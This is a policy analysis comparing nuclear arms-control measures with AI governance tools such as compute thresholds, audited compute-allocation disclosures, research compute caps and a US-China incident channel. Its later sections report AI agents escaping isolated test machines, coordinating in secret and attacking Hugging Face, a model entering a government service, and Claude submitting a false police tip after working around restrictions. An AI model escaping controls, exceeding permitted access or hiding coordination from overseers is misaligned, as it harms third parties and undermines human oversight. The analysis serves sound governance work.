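The parties to the Iran deals made better use of the time than those to the Agreed Framework, at least at first. They used the interim period to negotiate the fuller 2015 agreement. Iran then sold more oil and continued its research, but in 2020 the US State Department judged that Iran was not working on a weapon. In the last months before it withdrew from the agreement, the United States demanded tougher terms from its European allies, and no successor agreement followed.

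### War and the missing uranium

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs at 42 kg each. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the United States joined in, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. A leaked US military intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at one to two years (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). Even the longer estimate is much less than the seven years gained through the agreements, though repeated attacks could extend the delay.

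The bombing also caused inspectors to lose track of Iran's nuclear program. Iran hasn't let them return to the damaged sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel and the United States believe that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. If Iran also has the uranium, 300 IR-2m centrifuges could in theory finish enriching enough for one bomb in about five weeks.

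Diplomats have since tried to arrange another freeze. Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* that the talks had stalled by November 2025, after UN sanctions were restored. On 26 February 2026 Iran offered to stop enriching uranium for several years and then resume on a limited scale without accumulating enriched gas, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader.

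A ceasefire in April led to an interim memorandum, which the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. It allowed 60 days, or longer by agreement, to negotiate a final deal, and set a minimum step of diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Diluting it from 60% to 3.67% would increase the enrichment work remaining for each bomb more than tenfold. But the ceasefire broke down two weeks after its announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships and struck back, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

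In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*, 2026). A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). A new freeze would also be harder to verify than the one in 2013, when inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had declared and how many centrifuges it had installed at the plants they visited. Defense One (2026) reports that inspectors would now start without a clear idea of either.

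## Compute reporting and the caps it could support

The production freezes in North Korea and Iran limited reactors and centrifuges. The closest equivalent in AI is compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons for basing checks on compute: officials can measure it, and only a few companies have enough of it to train the most capable models. So far governments have used compute mainly to decide which companies must report or publish safety information. In November 2026 researchers at the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, proposed a stronger use. Auditors would check how each company divides its compute, and a government could then cap the share used to make AI more capable.

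### Thresholds in American and European law

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological. Companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, the results of safety tests and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Commerce Department sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, according to the proposed rule it published that September in the Federal Register (2024). The department did not name the companies, and the law it relied on keeps such answers confidential.

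The proposed rule would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reports, including plans for the following six months. A company that dropped below the threshold would still have had to file seven more reports confirming that nothing had changed. The rule also covered data centres, and Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) puts the threshold at 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of fast-linked chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40%, it would need about a month.

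The rule was not meant to slow AI. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make sure that industry can supply the military. The department said it wanted the information partly to decide whether the government needed to "stimulate development" of these models.

The department never finished the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and President Trump ended the reporting duty by revoking the underlying order on 20 January 2025. By most estimates, the first public model above 10^26 operations, the size the duty was written for, was Grok 3, which the company xAI released a month later.

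The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model does not pose such a risk, but otherwise it must test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

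Enforcement started a year later, on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine companies 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions.

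| Rule | Training threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the government on training, security and tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, testing and risk reduction | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A published safety framework, for the largest companies | In force since January 2026 |
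| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | A published safety framework, for the largest companies | From January 2027 |

The two state laws also require incident reports. Neither requires companies to report how much compute they use or what they use it for, so the threshold only determines which companies have to comply.

None of the four thresholds limits the size of a training run. A company may train a model ten times larger than the threshold if it does the paperwork, which costs little compared with the training run. There is no well-known case of a company postponing or shrinking a run because of one of these rules. Such cases could exist without outsiders knowing, since companies rarely explain how they chose the size of a run, but the rules have given them little reason to delay or train smaller models.

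The EU's power to keep a model off the market is a stronger restraint, though it mostly affects sales. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may also cover models that a company uses only in-house. Its example is an unreleased OpenAI research model that had the broadest confirmed role when the company's AI systems broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If this reading of the law is right, the Commission could ask about a model while its developer is still using it to build the next one, which matters more for recursive self-improvement than any rule about products.

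### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that regulators use a threshold as a filter to identify which models deserve a closer look, while sparing universities and small companies. A new threshold works fairly well for this limited purpose, but it works less well each year because developers keep learning to get the same performance from less compute.

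*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 22 months. Something that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would three years later take about

10^26 / 3.5³ ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

which is less than a quarter of even the European threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the yearly gain at between two- and sixfold, so the tenfold fall could take as little as 15 months or as much as 40.

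Even that range may be too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind these estimates can change them nearly tenfold. It also suggests that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. In that case, small models have improved less than the average implies, and the thresholds are becoming outdated more slowly than calculated above.

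Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that "reasoning training", a late stage of training that teaches models to work through problems, often adds more capability per operation than other late-stage methods. Developers can also use compute for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. After release, a model's abilities depend heavily on tools such as web search and programming environments. None of the four laws counts the compute a finished model uses to work out its answers, although developers are using a growing share of their chips for this.

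The largest training runs keep growing, so more and more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI has forecast roughly 10 to 80 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027. Many of them will be well behind the best. Regulators would have to keep raising the threshold to cover only the leading models, but keep lowering it to catch a particular dangerous ability, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

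A government could make a threshold binding by banning any training run above it, but research that improves algorithms could still continue. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing each of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute used to develop the most compute-intensive innovations had been doubling every year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because many useful innovations had needed little compute.

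Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, expects that a rule delaying only training runs would also create a "software overhang", a stock of improvements that companies have found but not yet used. Another country could steal these improvements before the next big run, and progress could jump when that run goes ahead. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 ended in the same kind of rebound. Lifland concludes that a rule should slow the research as well as the training.

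### Verified compute allocation disclosures

To limit research, a regulator has to know how much of it a company is doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could report this in "verified compute allocation disclosures" and let an outside auditor check the reports.

The company starts by logging everything its chips do. Each entry records who started a job, when it ran, what type of chip it used and how many chip-hours it took. For research jobs, the log also links to the code and datasets, and to any AI agents or further jobs that the first job launched. When a model answers questions, the log records which model it was, how much text went in and out, and whether the results feed into training. The log generally includes the conversation itself, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping it.

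Next the company adds up the hours and sorts them. A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, so the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as "capabilities" work. The definition is deliberately wide, covering experiments on algorithms and data, the training of more capable models and the in-house use of AI for either purpose. Safety research also counts if it makes models more capable. Chips that are switched off, broken or waiting for installation go into a separate category.

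The company then publishes the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of its error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not class as capabilities work. Larger projects are more likely to be drawn, so a company that mislabelled a big project would run a real risk of having to describe it in public.

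Finally, a third party audits the report. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks California already requires, then move them to documents where a false statement carries more serious liability, such as a company's financial filings. They think this would lead executives to check the figures carefully themselves.

The proposal illustrates the result with a made-up company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

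| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not make models more capable | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap would apply to the first two rows together, whose combined share of compute falls from 66% to 20%. The rest of the compute stays in use, so the company could earn more from customers while its research slowed. A pause, by contrast, leaves chips idle or forces companies to find other work for them quickly. The earlier plan by Lifland and his colleagues to reserve 70% of compute for outside customers had the same advantage over a pause, but it set minimums for approved uses. The new version limits capabilities research directly, so someone has to define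 what counts as capabilities research.

That definition is the weakest part of the scheme. Research that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more useful, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no sharp boundary. They argue that the exact line matters little as long as nothing on the permitted side has a large effect on capabilities. That may be true, but somebody still has to judge how large an effect is. Inspectors of nuclear material have an easier task because uranium-235 is the same substance whatever its owner intends to do with it.

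The auditor also depends on records that the company produces. Dean and Larsen warn that figures could drift in a company's favour without any deliberate lie, because staff know which answer is convenient. They consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a real slowdown, because companies have little reason to distort the numbers in a disclosure with no consequences but would have a very strong one under a binding cap. They propose additional audit measures for that case.

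Lifland argues that every other plan for slowing AI would need similar disclosures, except extreme measures such as switching the chips off. For example, a rule that companies must wait before using a new model for research works only if inspectors can see what all the chips are doing, including those the company says it uses for something else. The same is true of rules that ban training until certain safeguards are in place.

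### How much a cap would delay

According to a summary of Larsen and Dean's (2026) proposal, capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (the burst of progress they expect from recursive self-improvement) by about a year. They call this estimate rough and think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

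We can check how such a figure comes about. Suppose that the speed of progress varies with research compute raised to some power α. If a company goes from 64% to 15%, its speed under the cap, as a fraction of its normal speed, is

*g′*/*g* = (15/64)^α

If α is one half, speed varies with the square root of compute and the result is 0.48. The cap then roughly halves the rate of progress and gains about six months for every year it is in force. Starting from the 66% figure, which includes customer data used in training, makes almost no difference. Starting from 50%, as in Gan's scenario, reduces the gain to about five and a half months per year.

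A square root is a common choice, and both Cotra's model and Gan's imply it. Parrack (2026) suggests in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that 3.5 times the compute may make research about 1.9 times as fast, which corresponds to an α of 0.51. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45.

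These exponents may be too low for a severe cap, because they treat labour as separate from compute. AI now does a growing share of the labour, and it needs chips too. The training runs that turn new ideas into a better model also need chips. If a cap cuts experiments, AI researchers and training together, progress could slow nearly in proportion to the cut in compute, which would mean an α near one. However, companies would drop their least promising experiments first, which points to a smaller slowdown.

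When the dangerous capability would otherwise arrive matters just as much. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything is July 2027. His own model puts it in February 2029, mainly because he expects AI to improve more slowly at research judgement that is hard to test. Both models assume that total compute keeps growing about 2.8-fold a year.

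The next table combines these assumptions. Its third column uses the simple formula for time bought, which assumes that the normal speed stays constant. The last two columns assume that compute grows 2.8-fold a year with or without the cap, and show how much the milestone would be delayed if the cap began in January 2027 and stayed in place.

| α | Speed under the cap | Gain per year at constant speed | Delay if due in July 2027 | Delay if due in February 2029 |
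|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% of normal | 4 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 48% | 6 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 34% | 8 months | 8 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 23% | 9 months | 10 months | 16 months |

The results do not depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own development, provided the cap slows research by the same factor at every level of capability. The calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so it is a rough check on the estimate rather than a reproduction of it. A delay of about a year is plausible if the milestone is a couple of years away. If the milestone is due in mid-2027, a year looks optimistic, because the cap would have had little time to slow research.

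The table also shows that leaving the cap in place longer brings diminishing returns. At 2.8-fold growth, the 15% of compute a company can use for research will exceed today's 64% after about 17 months. The cap keeps the company at most 17 months behind where it would have been, whatever the value of α. To gain more time, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total number of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models a slowdown in compute growth and finds that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, as long as AI does not start an explosion through software alone. A one-off cut, by contrast, leaves the growth rate unchanged.

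The AI Futures Project's own staff think a fixed percentage also slows development at the wrong time. When Lifland and colleagues modelled their earlier version, most of the extra time came while AI was still relatively weak. They would prefer it later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) therefore suggest combining a cap, which takes effect immediately, with a waiting period before companies use new models for research. If a government could choose only one, they think the cap would be similar to or slightly better than the waiting period. A separate proposal, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, would add a progressive tax on research compute below the cap and a limit on the size of single training runs.

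All these figures assume that every leading developer is under the cap. An American rule would not bind Chinese companies, and Parrack's numbers show what that could mean. He puts the leading American company's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. If the American company spent 15% of its compute on research and the Chinese one 64%, the American company would have

3.5 × 15 / 64 = 0.82

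times as much research compute as its rival. It would go from a comfortable advantage to a slight disadvantage. Parrack nonetheless thinks that the United States can afford some pacing, because it could set the percentage at whatever level matched or exceeded China's research and use the rest of its chips for security and the wider economy. That would protect the American lead, but it also means that the cap could not be very tight. Lifland and colleagues accept a similar limit. They estimate that domestic rules alone can gain "at most a year or so", compared with years or even decades for an international agreement.

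The best evidence that a compute cap would slow AI development comes from Anthropic's recent history. METR attributed about 80% of the company's acceleration over the past year to AI. Tadepalli replies that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more compute for them. Once he accounts for this, AI's own share falls below 50%. If he is right, labour alone would not have produced the acceleration, and a limit on research compute would have prevented much of it. This conclusion is inferred from a model, and no company has yet operated under a cap.

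### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen think their extra audit measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor. Their summary doesn't specify whether that means 6% of all the company's compute or 6% of the compute it uses for capabilities research, which would be a much smaller amount.

If the 6% refers to the research allocation, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for research might really be using 15.9%. Under the square-root rule, the cap would still delay progress by about six months a year. If the 6% refers to all compute, the true share could be 21%, two fifths more than the rules allow, and the delay would fall to about five months.

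A tighter cap would be harder to enforce. Lifland and colleagues' August plan left 5% of compute for unrestricted research. An error of six percentage points would raise that to 11%, and research would go about 1.5 times as fast as intended. The IAEA has the same problem at large plutonium plants. In both cases the error depends on the total passing through the plant or data centre, and the amount that matters is a small part of that total.

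### The first bill to cap research compute

On 8 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would turn much of this into law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and advised one of its sponsoring organisations, so their criticisms carry more weight than their praise. The cap would begin on 1 April 2027. It would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now.

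Their biggest worry is an exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. They think algorithms have probably improved so much that a new model below this threshold can already outperform older, larger ones, so much important research could escape the limit. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. The reporting thresholds have the same weakness, but it would do more harm here because it may make a cap mostly ineffective, rather than just leaving some information unreported.

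The verification timetable is also weak. Companies would have to publish how they divide their compute, but independent checks would start only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit, and each company could choose its own method of counting operations. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests also took effect long before the two sides could check it properly, so they spent years arguing about cheating. If AI Futures Project forecasts are right, checks that start in October 2028 could come more than a year too late to matter.

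Lifland and colleagues estimate that the bill might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". The gain is likely to be smaller, given the blank percentage, the exemption and the late audits. The bill would at least let California's emergency services office limit the pace of AI in other ways from July 2027, without waiting for a new law.

### Checking the rules between rival countries

A government can back its domestic auditors with courts, fines and whistleblower protection. Lifland and colleagues think that auditors with a privileged employee's access should be enough to enforce domestic rules. An agreement between the United States and China would need much stronger verification, because a state can control the buildings, the equipment supply and the record keepers, and neither government would let the other's inspectors read its companies' code. *Verification for International AI Governance*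 (2025), by researchers at some two dozen institutions, observes that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether the parties can check compliance.

The simplest checks are the closest to being ready. The United Nations brief says that states could verify, now or in the near future, how much compute exists and how its owners allocate it. The amount is easier to verify than the allocation, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can count the chips in a building much as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. The brief also says that some countries are suspicious of any system for tracking advanced chips, because the United States and others already restrict exports of them.

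It is harder to learn what the chips are doing without also learning the owner's secrets. One approach is to add monitoring equipment to existing data centres, such as devices that record the traffic between chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes such a system for rival states. He presents it as his current best idea, with open questions for engineers and arms control experts to answer. Other researchers want to build the checks into the chips, which would leave out those already in use. Another proposal is to have computers produce mathematical proofs that a training run followed its declared plan, but many technical problems remain unsolved at the scale of a frontier model.

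The kind of agreement that is possible depends partly on the monitoring tools available. If the United States and China wanted to slow AI before better tools existed, Lifland and colleagues think each might have to switch off most of its chips for a time, because the other could confirm it. The cost would be enormous, since the same chips serve millions of customers. If monitoring equipment were ready in advance, the two countries could stop only the training and keep serving customers. Without it, negotiators might be tempted to limit the number of chips but not their use, much as SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry.

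Inspectors would also have to work much faster than the IAEA does. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses a proposal in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the other broke an agreement, and argues that in AI a delay of several days could be too long. A country that had kept many chips out of research could switch them all to research at once. By the time anyone noticed, its AI might have advanced a long way, or its engineers might have copied the results elsewhere.

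## Incident registries and hotlines

A hotline carries urgent messages between two governments, and an incident registry collects reports of accidents and near misses. Both are easier to negotiate than limits on AI development because nobody has to stop anything. Either can slow AI development only if somebody who learns of an incident then halts a project, opens an investigation, sues, or persuades the public to support stricter rules.

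### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, which opened on 30 August. Their leaders first made serious use of it in June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages during the war between Israel and its neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship.

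The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union changed how leaders behaved in a crisis, because each side could explain a military move before the other misread it. It had no visible effect on weapons development. Both countries went on testing and added thousands of warheads over the next decade.

Routine use came later, after the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1988. The centers exchanged thousands of notices about missile launches, inspections and weapons movements. The treaties specified what each notice had to contain and when it was due, so the staff seldom had to decide what was worth reporting.

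American crisis lines to China have been less dependable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined.

### Reporting nuclear accidents and biological research

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive dust that had not come from their own plant, and Sweden began asking questions. Moscow announced the accident that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

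Governments finished the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. It obliges a country to report "forthwith" any accident whose radiation might cross a border and endanger others. It has about 130 parties, including every country with a large nuclear industry. Countries now report serious accidents faster. Japan was in touch with the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, although it could not have hidden that accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country has ever reported an accident that would explain the ruthenium.

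The IAEA also runs voluntary databases. One covers lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material. About 145 countries contribute to it, and it holds more than 4,000 incidents since 1993. Another, run jointly with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, collects reports of faults at power reactors so that operators elsewhere can look for the same problem. These systems help the police and plant engineers, but they don't restrain any country's nuclear programme.

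The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, has the weakest reporting of all. Since 1987 its members have promised to file a declaration by 15 April each year. It covers their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and, since 1991, past weapons work. Slightly more than 100 of the nearly 190 members now file one, and participation passed half only in this decade. The Soviet Union filed declarations from the start while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia acknowledged the programme in its 1992 declaration, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The declarations gave some governments a reason to list their own laboratories, but there is little sign that this reporting slowed any weapons programme.

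### What AI developers have to report

The newer AI laws set deadlines and attach fines to them, as the table shows. It includes the two older treaties for comparison.

| Arrangement | What to report | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention | Accidents whose radiation may cross a border | "Forthwith" | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories, outbreaks, past programmes | 15 April each year | None |
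| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US-China channel | Not public | Not public | None announced |

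Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice accept firmer reporting deadlines, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

These deadlines are less strict than they look. The Soviet Union's notoriously late announcement of the Chernobyl accident would have met New York's 72-hour limit. And California's deadline is counted from when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report.

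The definitions also leave out a lot. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident California recognises, three involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI system that breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone qualifies only under the fourth, if at all. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't easily check whether companies file them.

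The public AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have run since 2020, lists more than a thousand cases, and the OECD keeps a similar collection. Both depend mainly on news stories, so they include cases where a chatbot embarrassed its owner but miss most of what happens inside AI companies.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington a better view of China's advances and weaknesses (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

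Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. Each government would tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described it as a way to communicate and nothing like a treaty. The Americans kept the discussion off chip export controls, which Beijing most wanted to reopen. China's commerce ministry called the AI part of these trade talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

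Trump and Xi approved the channel that week during Xi's state visit to Washington. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

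The two governments have published almost nothing about how the channel will work. Bessent said in November that it would let either side quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

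Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, has noticed the same gaps. It wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the next talks should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a party that fails to report. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to work on specifics in November.

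They probably did not. The White House had promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese government one "in November", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that officials had held the first meeting of a new trade board by video six days earlier, but mentions no equivalent session on AI. On 24 November, a caption in a column by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had taken place or that the channel was working.

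After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That might restrain how armies use AI, but it doesn't affect the pace of research. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

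Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The Cold War centres developed one by exchanging routine notices every week. A channel reserved for national security emergencies might go unused for years, and its operators would then have to use it for the first time during a crisis.

An AI channel would also depend more on honesty than the nuclear convention does. Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl more than a thousand kilometres away, but an AI system that escapes its controls inside a company's data centre leaves nothing for a foreign government to measure.

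### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing thousands of AI agents on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out, set up an unauthorised message board, and used it to coordinate an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that lasted several days. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

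The agents knew about the attack before any human did. An anonymous website, *The Hugging Face Incident*, summarises data on 1,206 agents, about 700 of which seem to have taken part. In at least 20 transcripts, an agent considered whether to join in this or other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

People outside the company learned about the attack in stages. The website's timeline ends on 12 July. METR published its account 45 days later, on 26 August. On 25 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. If OpenAI had discovered the attack on 12 July, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 July and a 15-day rule by 27 July. Under either rule, a regulator would have known at least 30 days before METR published, provided the incident met the legal definition. California's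 definition might cover it, because the agents were evading their developer's controls, but a lawyer could argue that the attack didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

METR could describe what the agents had done but had no power to order changes. OpenAI decided for itself what to do next. It paused some of its training in August and again in September after another model gained internet access.

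The US-China channel would probably not have carried a warning about this incident, because an American company's agents attacked another company based in the United States and no government system was involved. The channel would matter more if such agents got into a Chinese government network, because officials there might assume that Washington had sent them. Such an intrusion is plausible. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026, during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records, according to EconoTimes.

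### The false tip in Philadelphia

Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a website where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam and seems to have done no harm. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

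Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites without permission. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

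None of the AI laws in the table would clearly have required a report, because nobody was hurt and a single false tip is far from a catastrophe. A deadline counted from discovery also doesn't limit how long a company takes to notice an incident. Two months is a long time at the current pace of AI, and Anthropic could have replaced the model before the police heard what it had done.

The case is useful to a registry meant to slow development mainly as a near miss. The same failure in a more capable model, or on a website that people trusted more, could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. But companies have no legal duty to report such incidents, so a regulator would learn of them only from companies that report voluntarily.

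### From a report to a delay

The most direct route is a halt, which regulators in older industries have imposed after accidents. After part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for almost a year. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, regulators sent pilots new instructions and let the aircraft keep flying. They grounded it after a second crash in March 2019, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. In both industries, regulators already had the legal power to impose a halt.

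California's emergency services office, which receives reports under SB 53, has no such power. The European Commission has some, because it can restrict a model's sale in Europe. The companies themselves chose the halts that followed the AI incidents of 2026. Anthropic's suspension of internet access also limited only a narrow activity, since researchers can run many evaluations offline.

How much delay to expect from a registry depends on every step between the incident and the halt. In terms of the earlier formula for time bought, the expected delay from one incident is

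*p* × *q* × *T*(1 − *g′*/*g*) − *R*

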